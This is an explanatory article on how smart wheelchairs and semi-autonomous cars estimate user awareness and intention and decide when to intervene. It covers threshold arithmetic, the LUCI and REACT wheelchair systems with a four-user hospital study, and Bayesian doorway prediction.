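# How smart wheelchairs and semi-autonomous cars infer what their users are aware of, and when they step in

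## What the machine has to judge before it steps in

Smart wheelchairs and semi-autonomous cars are controlled jointly by a person and a computer. A smart wheelchair is a powered wheelchair with an added computer and sensors. A semi-autonomous car can steer, brake or hold its speed for part of a journey but needs a human driver for the rest. Both can detect obstacles and intervene by sounding a warning, limiting the speed, braking, steering, or refusing to hand control back to the person. Whether an intervention helps depends on the person as much as on the obstacle, since someone who has already seen the danger usually has a plan for it.

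A car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stopped car in its lane. The radar has detected the stopped car, but the driver has not braked. The driver may have seen it several seconds ago and be waiting for a gap in the next lane, in which case an alarm would be a nuisance and a hard automatic stop could cause a rear-end collision. The radar signal would be the same if the driver were instead reading a message.

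A wheelchair user rolling towards a table may have misjudged a turn and be about to hit the table's edge, or may want to pull up to it for lunch. Distance and speed are weak evidence here, because anyone who wants to eat at a table has to get close to it. *MAAD* (Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues, 2021) names smart wheelchairs and semi-autonomous cars as two places where a machine could use an estimate of a person's "attended awareness", meaning the parts of a scene that the person has recently looked at and probably still has in mind.

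### Gaze, awareness, intention and readiness

A camera facing the driver can measure where the eyes point, with some error. The machine has to infer everything else relevant to deciding whether to step in.

Where a person looks doesn't always match what they have noticed. Gopinath and colleagues point out that peripheral vision alone can make people aware of things in many settings, so a driver may know about a car without ever looking directly at it. Drivers also sometimes look straight at an obstacle and fail to notice it.

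The usual account of noticing comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1995 divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the things around you, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. The driver has to see the stopped car, understand that it is stationary, and expect to reach it within a few seconds. A driver who sees the car but thinks it is moving with the traffic has perceived it but not comprehended that it is stopped, and can still hit it. Gaze is mostly evidence of perception, the level Gopinath and colleagues concentrated on.

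Intention is what the person is trying to do. In the wheelchair example, the user may be fully aware of the surroundings, but the machine still cannot act sensibly without some idea of where the user wants to end up. Intention matters in the car too, since the driver who is waiting for a gap has noticed the obstacle and plans to go round it.

The machine also has to judge whether the person can act in time. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated driving, covers part of this with the term "receptivity", a person's ability to focus attention reliably and appropriately in response to a stimulus. A driver who feels the car pull sharply to the left after a tyre bursts, and responds, is receptive. But a receptive person can still be slow to act if they have a laptop on their knees and both feet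 tucked under the seat. The problem may be harder for wheelchair users. Leaman and La (2017), in *A Comprehensive Review of Smart Wheelchairs*, note that many users of powered chairs have difficulty with everyday manoeuvres. Someone with a tremor can see the door frame and want to go through the door, but be unable to hold the joystick steady enough to do it.

The machine has to distinguish these cases because they call for different help. A warning suits a driver who has not noticed the hazard and could still brake. It does not help the person with the tremor, who needs a steering correction. The person who wants to reach the table mostly needs the machine not to intervene.

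### Shared control and the levels of automation

Shared control, in the broad sense, is any arrangement in which a person and a machine both influence the motion of one vehicle. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) defines it more narrowly, requiring the human and the robot to act at the same time on a task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances. This definition excludes systems that only warn. It also excludes traded control, in which the person stops driving for a while and takes over again later, as in a car that drives itself on the motorway and returns control at the exit. The broad sense includes both. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "arbitration law" for the rule that combines the person's input with the machine's. Such a rule can take into account an estimate of what the person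 has noticed or wants. A bad estimate can lower performance, and according to *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026), a mismatch between assumed and actual human behaviour may also erode the person's authority over the machine.

For cars, SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the system can drive wherever a typically skilled human could). At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2, partial automation, it does both, but the driver must constantly watch the road and correct the system's mistakes. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving in set conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway. The person may look away but must resume driving when the car signals them to. SAE calls this signal a "request to intervene"; "takeover request" means the same thing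 and avoids confusion with interventions by the machine. From Level 4 upwards the system can bring the car to a safe stop without human help. Warnings and automatic emergency braking don't count towards a car's level because they act only briefly, so a Level 0 car may have both.

SAE International's levels of driving automation describe what the driver is supposed to do. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is neglecting the role of driver but, in SAE's terms, still has it. The level alone therefore doesn't show whether the driver of a Level 2 car is attentive. To check, manufacturers fit a driver monitoring system, usually a camera facing the driver and software that judges attentiveness from the images.

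### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

These systems are never certain, so their designers have to choose how sure a system must be before it acts. It can make a miss, where it fails to intervene when the situation calls for it, or a false alarm, where it intervenes when the person doesn't need it.

Let p be the probability that the person has not noticed the hazard. If the machine stays out, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. If it steps in, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Stepping in is cheaper when

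p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general form of this threshold for any choice between two possibilities. Suppose a false alarm does 2 units of harm and a miss does 100. The machine should then step in if the probability that the driver hasn't seen the stopped car is above 2/102, or about 0.02. It should therefore step in even when it is 97% likely that the driver has seen the car. Similarly, in Elkan's own example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

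The threshold depends on the action as well as the hazard. If the harm of a needless chime is scored at only 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.002. If a needless emergency stop in heavy traffic is scored at 25, it rises to 0.2. This favors chiming on weak evidence and braking only on stronger evidence, and some designs work roughly this way. The system in *CARPAL* (2020) may take over from the driver only when confidence in its predictions is high, and otherwise it warns. For a wheelchair, bumping a table might be scored at 10 and wrongly stopping the user at 5, which gives a threshold of a third. At the top of a staircase, a miss might be scored at 1,000, and the threshold falls to about 0.005.

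The rule assumes that a person who has not noticed the hazard will crash, and that the intervention will prevent the crash. These simplifications matter in practice. Warnings, for example, often fail. If a warning that does 2 units of harm when needless works only half the time, it prevents 50 units of harm on average instead of 100, and the threshold nearly doubles, to 2/52, or about 0.04.

The other difficulty is making p an accurate probability. With a threshold of 0.02, the software has to distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance. Elkan noted that one common type of classifier tends to give estimates too close to 0 or 1, even when it ranks cases in the right order, and recommended setting its threshold by experiment. The training data can also bias the estimate. Suppose engineers train an estimator on laboratory recordings in which people miss half the hazards, and it gives p = 0.5 for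 a new case. The evidence in that case doesn't point either way, so on a road where drivers miss one hazard in a hundred, the same evidence should give p = 0.01, and the machine should not step in. Elkan worked out the correction for this, but it requires knowing how often real drivers miss hazards, which is hard to find out.

### How many seconds there are

The rule also has to specify when to act. The car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at perhaps 7 m/s² on a dry road, so its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 900/14, which is about 64 m. It covers that distance in 2.1 s at its present speed. To avoid the crash, full braking has to begin by the time the time to collision falls to 2.1 s (time to collision is the seconds left before impact if nothing changes). A driver who needs 1.5 s to react to a warning travels another 45 m before braking begins, so the warning has to sound no later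 than 109 m before impact, at a time to collision of 3.6 s.

Until 3.6 s before a collision, the machine can wait, because a later warning will still give the driver time to stop. At 2.1 s it has to brake, whatever the driver has seen. In the 1.5 s between, its decision depends on its estimate of whether the driver has seen the stopped car. A driver who has seen it and has a foot over the brake can still stop without help. A driver who has not seen it can no longer stop in time, even if warned immediately, so the car has to brake itself to avoid the collision. Neither driver has braked yet, so the car's motion does not show whether the driver has seen the stopped car.

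If the machine can judge sooner, it can also intervene more gently. A car that starts braking 3.6 s before it would reach an obstacle can stop short of it with a steady deceleration of 4.1 m/s². If it waits until 2.1 s, it needs the full 7 m/s².

The interval is as long as the driver's reaction time. If the driver is deep in a film and needs 2.5 s, the warning has to come by 4.6 s, so a system that estimates awareness well but readiness badly will still warn too late. *Considering Human Factors in Risk Maps for Robust and Foresighted Driver Warning* (Puphal, Hirano and colleagues, 2023) describes software that includes sensed driver errors in its traffic forecast. In simulated lane changes and intersections, it could in some cases warn several seconds earlier than systems that ignored the driver. That is a lot on this scale, though a simulation provides cleaner data on driver errors than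 a camera would.

A smart wheelchair needs less room to stop than a car, so it can wait until quite late to decide whether to step in. At 1 m/s, with gentle braking of 1 m/s², it stops in half a metre. The hard part is working out what the user wants.

Results from real driving are less encouraging. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), an alarm that tried to predict when drivers would take back control from their cars' automation caught 102 of 308 takeovers (33%) and sounded falsely in 2.3% of the stretches of driving used for comparison. It sounded at least a second ahead for only 61 of the 308 takeovers. The median lead for all the takeovers it caught was 1 s, less than the 1.5 s reaction time assumed above. A looser setting caught 57% of takeovers but raised the false-alarm rate to 10%.

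Which setting is better depends on the penalties for each error and on how common the events are. If the penalties are again 2 for a false alarm and 100 for a miss, and every missed takeover counts as a miss (a stretch, since many takeovers are routine), the looser alarm is better when more than about one window in 160 contains a takeover. Below that, its extra false alarms outweigh the extra takeovers it catches. Neither false-alarm rate is per hour of driving, which is the rate a driver experiences.

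### What errors do to the person over time

False alarms can annoy people into switching the machine off. *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that many drivers found lane departure alerts annoying and disabled them, which may have limited the systems' early effect on crashes. The problem seems fixable, as the researchers found the lane systems on in 87% of nearly 2,400 vehicles brought to dealerships around Washington, D.C., compared with 51% in an earlier study. They credit carmakers with largely solving the annoyance problem.

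The same test applies to driver monitoring. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* covers a survey of nearly 3,500 owners, 87% of whom kept the attention monitor on for all or most drives. The few who had turned it off in their settings complained that the alerts were annoying and too frequent. Most drivers said they sometimes got alerts when they were neither drowsy nor distracted, though some of them seem to have misunderstood what should trigger the system. Whether the driver or the system was right probably makes little difference to the driver's decision to turn it off.

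British drivers seem less patient. In Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars*, a January 2025 survey of 1,584 car owners, 30% turned off blind-spot monitoring at least some of the time. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, which assesses vehicle risk for insurers, says in CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows* that a car that intervenes sooner is more insurable and more annoying. A system that its owner has switched off misses every hazard, so C_false has to include some share of those future misses. That raises the threshold above 0.02, though no formula gives the size of the increase.

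A false alarm in a smart wheelchair restricts the user's freedom to move. A driver who gets a needless chime still arrives, but a wheelchair user whose chair wrongly refuses to approach a table can't reach it. Leaman and La say a chair should ideally give each user as much control as possible and help only when the user requires it.

Misses do harm less visibly, by encouraging overreliance, which means trusting an automated system beyond its abilities and so failing to supervise it. Most misses end harmlessly. A driver using a Level 2 system looks at a phone for six seconds, the monitor stays silent, and the road happens to be clear. The driver then becomes a little more convinced that looking away is safe. Abbink and colleagues list overreliance, along with loss of skill and loss of situation awareness, among the problems of traded control that researchers identified in aviation decades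 ago and that persist. In July 2026, Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* reported that transport specialists ranked drivers' misuse of assistance technology, together with distraction by in-car features, above mechanical problems as a danger on the road. The survey measured opinion, not crashes, but two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, give its finding some support.

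Overreliance also complicates the threshold calculation, which assumes that the machine's warnings don't affect p. Over months of use, a driver who has come to expect warnings may look up less often and so miss a larger share of hazards.

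## A wheelchair that steps in without judging its user

LUCI is an add-on for powered wheelchairs, sold by a Tennessee company of the same name, that slows the chair near obstacles and drop-offs such as kerbs and stairs. It doesn't estimate what the driver has noticed or wants. Guo and Shi (2026), in *Autonomous Wheelchairs Deployment in Healthcare Facilities*, treat it as the main example of a design that enforces safety and leaves navigation to the user. They contrast it with chairs that drive themselves between preset destinations, such as the ones the company WHILL runs in airports. Those chairs don't have to guess where the passenger wants to go because the route is set in advance, whereas LUCI users can go anywhere and the software has to help without knowing their destination.

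### How LUCI limits the joystick

LUCI's basic rule, given in its safety report (LUCI, 2021), is that the system can reduce what the user asks for with the joystick but never add to it. Radar, ultrasonic sensors and stereo cameras measure the surroundings. Loke, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, describe how the software turns these measurements into limits. It treats every command as a point inside a circle, where the direction from the centre sets how the chair turns and the distance from the centre sets how fast it moves. It divides the circle into eight zones and the area around the chair into eight matching ones. Each zone has one limit on linear speed and one on turning, and LUCI recalculates all 16 limits ten times a second.

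If a full push counts as 100 and the limit straight ahead is 30, a user who pushes at 80 gets 30, and one who pushes at 20 gets 20. A low enough limit stops the chair, because very small commands produce no motion. *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes such a dead zone in the same model of chair that Loke and colleagues used.

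LUCI's only allowance for the person is a reaction-time setting. For a user who needs more than a second to react, it starts slowing the chair earlier and more gradually, though the stopping point is the same. The setting covers part of readiness, but it is fixed for each user and doesn't change if they are tired or looking away.

LUCI also has no emergency brake because, according to the company, a sudden stop could tip the chair or throw the user out. It therefore has to start slowing the chair early. The company's everyday tests ran at about 3.5 mph, or 1.6 m/s. With the gentle braking of 1 m/s² assumed earlier, a chair needs about 1.3 m to stop from that speed, and a one-second delay adds 1.6 m. The sensors reach up to 3.5 m forward, which is enough, but only 1 m backward, so the chair has to reverse more slowly to have the same protection.

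LUCI doesn't limit the chair's movement for anything higher than its power base, so the user can roll under a desk or the dining table from the previous section. For anyone who wants the chair to stop at the same spot every time, the company suggested putting a box underneath. This means the system doesn't have to guess whether the user wants to eat, but it also fails to react to some things that can hurt. According to the company, the side sensors detect a wall or a person's leg but not toes, a wall shelf or a doorknob.

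In the company's tests, the system always slowed the chair before it hit a stationary object that the sensors had detected, and stopped it completely about 95% of the time. LUCI reported a false-positive rate of about 4%, counting cases where an experienced user had to override the system although there was no real obstacle. That figure covers 232 driving scenarios across four wheelchair models. Nine scenarios needed an unexpected override, none of them in the mock home and five of them among the 16 attempts to drive into or out of an accessible van. LUCI excluded turning round inside the van because the space was too tight for many of the models to do it without an override.

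### From slowing to steering

Slowing the chair can leave the user stuck. Someone who keeps veering towards a door frame will creep up to it and stop, and then has to back out and try again. REACT, the algorithm that Loke and colleagues built on top of LUCI, tries to get the user past the obstacle by changing the direction of travel. It runs 40 times a second and goes through these steps:

1. It converts the user's command into a heading and a magnitude.
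2. It looks up LUCI's limit for the zone the heading points into, and averages the ten most recent values. This smoothed limit keeps one noisy sensor reading from switching the steering on and off.
3. It engages only if the user's command exceeds the smoothed limit and the smoothed limit is no higher than a set value, the REACT threshold. Otherwise it passes the command through unchanged, and LUCI's ordinary slowing still applies.
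4. If it engages, it takes 21 candidate headings spread evenly over a 120-degree cone, centred on the user's own heading, and scores each one.
5. It sends the chair along the heading with the highest score, at the user's magnitude or at the limit for that zone, whichever is lower.

The REACT threshold goes up with the chair's speed, so the steering engages sooner when the chair is moving fast.

The score rewards a high limit, which means open space, and penalises distance from the direction the user chose:

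score = 1.25 × limit − 50 × angle from the user's heading (in radians).

In the published formula the angle term has a plus sign, which would raise the score for turning away from the user's heading. The surrounding text describes the opposite, so the designers almost certainly meant a minus sign. Limits run from 0 to 100, so open space can add as many as 125 points, while the largest possible turn, 60 degrees, subtracts only about 52. Loke and colleagues chose to favour safety over closeness to the user's heading and note that this can make the redirection more aggressive.

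In this example, which uses invented numbers, a user is heading for a doorway ahead and to the left. The user pushes at 80 and aims 10 degrees left of straight ahead, which is not far enough, so the chair is going to hit the frame. Each zone spans 45 degrees and has a single limit, and the REACT threshold is 40.

| Zone | What is there | Limit | Best candidate heading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
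| Front | Door frame | 20 | 10° left (the user's own) | 25.0 |
| Front left | The opening | 70 | 28° left | 71.8 |
| Front right | Wall | 10 | 26° right | −18.9 |
| Left | Cupboard | 50 | 70° left | 10.1 |

The user's requested speed of 80 is above the limit of 20, and that limit is below the REACT threshold, so REACT engages. It sends the chair 28 degrees left at 70. LUCI alone would have kept the chair moving towards the frame at 20. REACT moves the chair much faster than LUCI would have, but never faster than the user asked.

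The smoothing adds a short delay. If the limit falls from 100 to 20 all at once, the average takes eight cycles, or 0.2 s, to drop below 40. LUCI itself slows the chair during that delay.

If the cupboard were not there and the left zone had a limit of 100, the heading 70 degrees left would score 72.6, slightly more than the opening. The chair would turn 60 degrees away from where the user pointed it and miss the door. The calculation does not represent the doorway as a place the user wants to reach.

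### Why REACT does not infer intention

Loke and colleagues deliberately left the user's intention out of their wheelchair's decisions. Many shared-control wheelchairs predict where the user is going and blend the user's command with the machine's plan. Loke and colleagues cite earlier work in which such blending stalled or behaved unpredictably when the prediction was ambiguous. They also argue that the assumptions behind the predictions may not hold from one task, day or control device to the next.

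A joystick gives a direction and a strength. A sip-and-puff device, which the user works by breathing into a tube, gives four fixed commands. Clinicians often set up sip-and-puff chairs to keep moving forward while the user gives only turning commands, so the user may be sending nothing new as the chair nears a wall. A head array has three switches in the headrest and normally controls one dimension at a time. A model that learned to infer intention from joystick movements would get little information from either of the other devices.

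REACT still assumes that the user's current heading is roughly the one they want. This is a weaker assumption than a prediction of their destination, but it is least reliable for users with a tremor.

A good argument for going by the surroundings alone is that a system can't misjudge its user's awareness or intentions if it doesn't estimate them. It also needs no training data about the user. At the top of a staircase, the threshold for intervening is so low that an estimate would rarely change the decision. Near furniture, an estimate would matter more, but a needless intervention there usually only slows the chair.

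### Four users in a hospital

To test the system, the researchers recruited four people who already drove powered wheelchairs but had never used a smart one, and who had different impairments and controls. They planned five sessions for each person: a fitting visit, three driving visits and a final visit to try tasks the user chose. At each driving visit, the user did every task once without help, once with LUCI and once with LUCI plus REACT, in varying order. The tasks included doorways, ramps, lifts, reversing down a corridor and docking beside a bed. The tests took place in a working hospital, in a space where other patients were having physiotherapy. One of the paper's six authors works for LUCI.

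The fourth user, who drove with a head array, completed only one driving visit because the study chair couldn't meet his seating needs. The table gives the results for the other three in the order no help, LUCI, LUCI plus REACT. An incident is a collision, a drop-off or an emergency stop by the experimenters. The capacity score is a clinician's rating of how well the person carried out the tasks.

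| User | Incidents | Trials with no incident (%) | Capacity score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, 65, motor neurone disease (ALS), joystick | 3 / 3 / 2 | 94 / 94 / 94 | 91.3 / 92.4 / 90.2 |
| P2, 64, spinal cord injury, sip-and-puff | 16 / 9 / 3 | 72 / 83 / 92 | 84.0 / 88.9 / 96.0 |
| P3, 29, cerebral palsy, impaired vision and hearing, joystick | 33 / 4 / 7 | 55 / 85 / 80 | 49.3 / 84.0 / 78.7 |

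P1 already drove well, and the assistance made almost no difference. P2 did best with REACT. P3 improved greatly with either system and did slightly better with LUCI alone.

P3 rated his own performance highest with REACT, at 92.0 out of 100 against 89.3 with LUCI and 74.7 without help, although the clinicians' scores and the incident counts were best with LUCI. His comfort ratings were also highest with REACT, reaching 7 out of 7. But his score on the questionnaire's frequency measure was lowest with REACT, at 34.7 against 41.3 for each of the other conditions, which Loke and colleagues take to mean that he expected to use it less in his own surroundings. They suggest that the chair's unexpected changes of direction disoriented him because he could not see well enough to tell why it had turned. At the final visit he preferred a less aggressive setting and said that the smaller redirections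 made the chair easier to use.

That explanation is plausible, and the design supports it. When LUCI slows the chair, the chair still goes roughly where the user pointed it. After a REACT intervention, the user also has to work out which way the chair is now facing. P3, who drives with a sight cane in his other hand, was the user least able to do that by looking.

Users who see well can object to the steering for other reasons. In *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments*, How, Wang and Mihailidis (2013) surveyed earlier designs and noted that some cognitively able drivers may have fought the assistance of CARMEN, a wheelchair that shared the steering with them. Their own add-on was closer to LUCI. It blocked movement towards occupied zones, and if the chair stayed stopped for about two seconds, it played a spoken suggestion such as "try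 turning left" rather than turning the chair itself. In trials with two older adults, it reduced collisions but did not shorten their time to finish the course.

Four case studies can show that a system runs with different controls and that the same assistance can suit one person and bother another, but not how much wheelchair users benefit on average. Some of the differences within a single user are also too small to mean much. If LUCI alone and LUCI plus REACT were equally safe for P3, chance would still split his 11 incidents at least as unevenly as 4 and 7 more than half the time. For P2, equally safe systems would produce a split at least as uneven as 9 incidents with LUCI and 3 with REACT about one time in seven. P3's fall from 33 incidents to 4 with LUCI is far too large to put down to chance, even allowing for one bad run producing several incidents. So the evidence that LUCI helped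 P3 is strong, but the evidence for choosing between LUCI and REACT is weak for both users.

The study also can't separate the system's effect from that of an unfamiliar chair, and it provides little evidence about rare accidents such as a fall down a staircase. P2 skipped most of the reversing tasks, so his totals aren't directly comparable with P3's. *SWADAPT1* (Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, 2021) tested another anti-collision add-on under more controlled conditions, counting collisions on three standard circuits of increasing difficulty. This makes it easier to compare users, but the setting is less realistic.

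P2 and P3 reported that over the visits they came to understand the assistance better and were starting to drive differently to take advantage of it. This may be sensible, since a driver who knows that REACT will bring the chair through a doorway can stop making small corrections. It could also be early overreliance, and a few sessions aren't enough to tell.

### Docking at a bed, and the override button

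A user who wants to transfer to a bed has to bring the chair right up against it. Suppose the push is 30, the limit towards the bed has dropped to 10, and the limit along the side of the bed is 60. These numbers meet both of REACT's conditions, so REACT turns the chair to run alongside the bed, just as it would if the user had not noticed it. LUCI alone would stop the chair short. Neither system has an input that distinguishes a bed the user wants to reach from one the user hasn't seen.

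The user can supply the missing information only by pressing a button. On LUCI's control panel, one press switches off collision and drop-off protection for 20 seconds, or until the next press. LUCI encouraged people to use the button and listed times when contact is intentional, such as pushing a door open with the footplate or jamming the chair against a surface for a safe transfer. None of these cases count towards the 4% false-positive rate, because the obstacle is real, so the rate of unwanted interventions is higher.

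REACT has its own switch, so users can turn it off and keep LUCI's slowing. Each participant chose either a plain on-off button or one that turned REACT off for 30 seconds and then back on. The researchers could connect external switches for people who couldn't reach the buttons.

The University of Michigan's *Merging autonomy with manual control for wheelchair users* (2025) also says wheelchair users want to be able to override the computer. LUCI's button, however, removes all the protection at once, so at 1 m/s the chair travels 20 metres in 20 seconds with no kerb detection. In School Health's *The Gap in Wheelchair Safety No One Talks About*, a LUCI user with impaired vision, who likes the product overall, writes that it won't let the chair up or down a van ramp. The user has to override it there but would rather have its help. In the hospital study, by contrast, P3 and P4 both chose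 to try a van ramp, where their caregivers normally drive the chair for them, and said they were confident doing so only with the assistance on.

The user must also either press the override after the chair has already slowed or turned, or remember to press it beforehand. To dock at the bed without the override, the chair would need some evidence of where the user is trying to go.

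## Wheelchairs that estimate the user's intention and attention

The way a chair is already moving gives some evidence of where its user wants to go. In 2008 Carlson and Demiris, in *Human-Wheelchair Collaboration Through Prediction of Intention and Adaptive Assistance*, described a powered wheelchair that uses this evidence to help people through doorways. A camera pointing up at printed markers on the ceiling locates the chair on a stored map to within 5 cm. The map also holds a short list of likely targets, such as doorways, which the designers enter by hand. For each target the software calculates a score:

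confidence = e^(−d) × e^(−2a/π)

Here d is the distance to the target in metres and a is the angle, in radians, between the chair's heading and the direction of the target. The score is close to 1 when the chair is at the doorway and facing it, and falls quickly as the chair moves or turns away. If no target scores above 0.2, the joystick works as usual. Otherwise the software assumes the highest-scoring target is the user's goal.

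A chair pointing straight at a doorway reaches a score of 0.2 at 1.6 m. If it is pointing 45 degrees to one side, it has to come within 1.1 m to reach the same score. The joystick affects the score only by moving the chair, since it doesn't appear in the formula.

### How confidence sets the amount of help

Once the software has settled on a doorway, it plans a smooth path through it. In the fuller version of the system, which Carlson and Demiris, in *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair*, evaluated in 2012, the motors receive a blend of two commands:

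command = G × [C × (command that follows the path) + (1 − C) × (user's command)]

C is the confidence score, so when the chair is half a metre from the doorway and facing it, the path supplies about 61% of the blend. G depends on how hard the user pushes the joystick in the direction of the path, so letting go stops the chair and pushing across the path slows it down. A user who changes their mind can reverse along the path until the confidence score drops below 0.2 and normal control returns. A separate module uses a laser scan to check whether the chair's next movement would cause a collision and, if so, searches for the nearest safe direction, much as REACT does.

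The formula can also trigger assistance when the user is only passing a doorway. Suppose a user drives down a corridor close to the wall and passes half a metre from the centre of an open doorway. The score rises above 0.2 about 1.3 m before the doorway, peaks at about 0.3, and falls below 0.2 just after the chair has passed. Between those points the chair would slow down and drift towards the opening. The effect is fairly mild because the machine's share of the blend never exceeds about 30%, but a user with weak hands might still end up in the wrong room.

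### What the drivers did with the help

Carlson and Demiris recruited 21 able-bodied volunteers, aged 17 to 47, to drive a wheelchair around an office circuit with three doorways, the narrowest of which left 10 cm of clearance in total. To make driving harder, they gave each person a second task. One quarter of a screen lit up at random, and the driver had to press the matching button with the left hand. Slow or wrong presses suggest that driving is taking up more of a person's attention. An eye tracker recorded where the drivers looked. Each person drove both with and without assistance, and half started with it. The analysis used the second lap in each condition.

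| Measure | No assistance | Assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers with at least one collision | 76% | One collision in all, after a castor bearing broke |
| Average lap time | 32.6 s | 3.7 s longer |
| Reaction time at doorways | 706 ms | 521 ms |
| Reaction time elsewhere | 531 ms | 470 ms |
| Wrong button presses | 9.2% | 6.6% |

The drop in collisions is large and convincing. The improvement in reaction time was barely statistically significant at doorways (p = 0.045) and not significant elsewhere. Drivers also said they had to concentrate less with assistance, the only questionnaire item that differed significantly.

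It is harder to tell how much of this came from predicting intention. The assisted condition included the obstacle-avoidance module, which would have prevented some of the collisions on its own. A wrong guess about the driver's goal also had little chance to do harm, because the predictor's three possible targets were the three doorways that every driver had to go through.

The eye-tracking result matters more for awareness. With assistance, the drivers' points of gaze were 15.8% less spread out horizontally and 18.0% less vertically, because most people spent more of the lap looking at the screen. Carlson and Demiris take this as a sign that driving demanded less of them, and it probably did. But it also means they were checking their surroundings less. An earlier pilot, *Using Visual Attention to Evaluate Collaborative Control Architectures for Human Robot Interaction*, had found that visual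 attention rose when it was expected to fall. Carlson and Demiris suggest that drivers became more comfortable once the chair had obstacle avoidance.

They also tested one regular wheelchair user, who has a chronic pain condition and arthritis. She had two minor crashes without assistance. With it, her reaction time away from doorways fell from 1,032 to 541 ms, and the spread of her gaze fell by more than 40% in both directions. She liked being able to get close enough to a water cooler to get a drink, but complained that the chair sometimes overcompensated when it predicted a collision and could not detect overhanging tabletops. Her narrower gaze makes the second problem worse, because a driver who relies on the chair to watch for obstacles is less likely to spot a tabletop it cannot detect. The chair could not detect that she was looking around less, since only the researchers used the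 eye tracker's data.

### Weighing two doorways with Bayes' rule

The confidence score treats every user alike and keeps no record of what the user did a second ago. Demeester, Nuttin and colleagues at the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium took a different approach in *A model-based, probabilistic framework for plan recognition in shared wheelchair control* (2003). They objected to the usual design of the time, which had a separate mode for each manoeuvre, such as avoiding obstacles or driving through a door, and instead kept a probability for each plan the user might have. The group's later paper, *User-adapted plan recognition and user-adapted shared control*, added a model fitted to the individual user.

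The probabilities change by Bayes' rule. After each joystick reading,

P(door | reading) = P(reading | door) × P(door) / P(reading)

P(door) is the door's probability before the reading, and P(reading | door) is how likely this user would be to move the joystick that way if they wanted that door. P(reading) is the same for every door, so dividing by it only rescales the results to add up to 1.

In this invented example, a wheelchair faces a doorway 2 m away on the left and another 3 m away on the right. Narayanan, Spalanzani and Babel (2016), in *A semi-autonomous framework for human-aware and user intention driven wheelchair mobility assistance*, suggest making each doorway's starting probability inversely proportional to its distance, which gives 0.6 for the left and 0.4 for the right. The user then pushes the joystick right, right again and then left.

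Suppose first that the user has a steady hand and pushes towards the intended door 90% of the time. After the first reading, the probability of the right door is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42 = 0.86

A second user has a tremor and pushes towards the intended door only 60% of the time. The same three readings lead to quite different conclusions:

| Probability of the right door | Steady user | User with a tremor |
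|---|---|---|
| Before any reading | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After "right" | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| After "right" | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| After "left" | 0.86 | 0.50 |

If the chair steers only when a door's probability is above 0.8, it helps the steady user but not the one with a tremor, who needs the help more but gives weaker evidence of what they want. Using the steady user's model for everyone would make things worse, because a user with a tremor who wants the left door will push right twice in a row 16% of the time, and the chair would then be 98% sure of the wrong door. This is a good reason to fit the model to each person, as Vanhooydonck, Demeester and colleagues (2010) also set out to do in *Adaptable navigational assistance for intelligent wheelchairs*.

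The example also treats the three readings as independent, which real readings aren't. A hand that is leaning right will still be leaning right a tenth of a second later. Software that counted ten samples as ten separate pieces of evidence would be almost certain within a second that the user wanted to go right, even if they didn't.

Narayanan and colleagues calculate P(reading | door) from the angle between the joystick and the direction of the door. Their printed formula gives negative values for wide angles, so they probably meant 1 − angle/180°, rescaled so the values add up to 1. With that correction, if the two doors are 60 degrees apart and the user points straight at the right-hand one, it gets 0.6 and the left-hand one gets 0.4. The starting probabilities favour the left-hand door because it is a metre closer, so the combined result is 50:50 even though the user is pointing straight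 at the other door.

Narayanan and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by predicting only short-term goals. In places with no stored destinations, the software picks a point a little way ahead in the direction of the joystick, plans a safe path to it, and picks a new one when the chair reaches it or strays too far. A wrong guess causes a metre or two of odd steering. Because the software relies on the joystick's direction, it is little help to someone who can't keep the joystick pointing roughly the right way.

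### Mode confusion

RADHAR ("Robotic ADaptation to Humans Adapting to Robots"), a project funded by the European Union, was also coordinated from Leuven. *Intelligent Robotic wheelchair*, a page on the EU's research database CORDIS, describes a plan to combine uncertain information from the chair's sensors and the driver's steering, and to adjust the chair's autonomy to the driver's abilities and wishes. One aim was to avoid mode confusion, in which the person is wrong about what the automation is doing. The page gives the example of pilots who misjudged the state of their autopilot, an error that investigators have linked to some plane crashes.

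Mode confusion might occur in a wheelchair when a user driving along a wall believes the chair is only keeping its distance from the wall, but it has switched to a door-passing mode. When the chair turns towards an opening, the user pushes hard the other way to correct what looks like a fault. The chair leaves door-passing mode halfway through the turn, so the correction takes full effect and swings the chair too far. The user's correction and the chair's mode changes were both reasonable, given the information each was based on.

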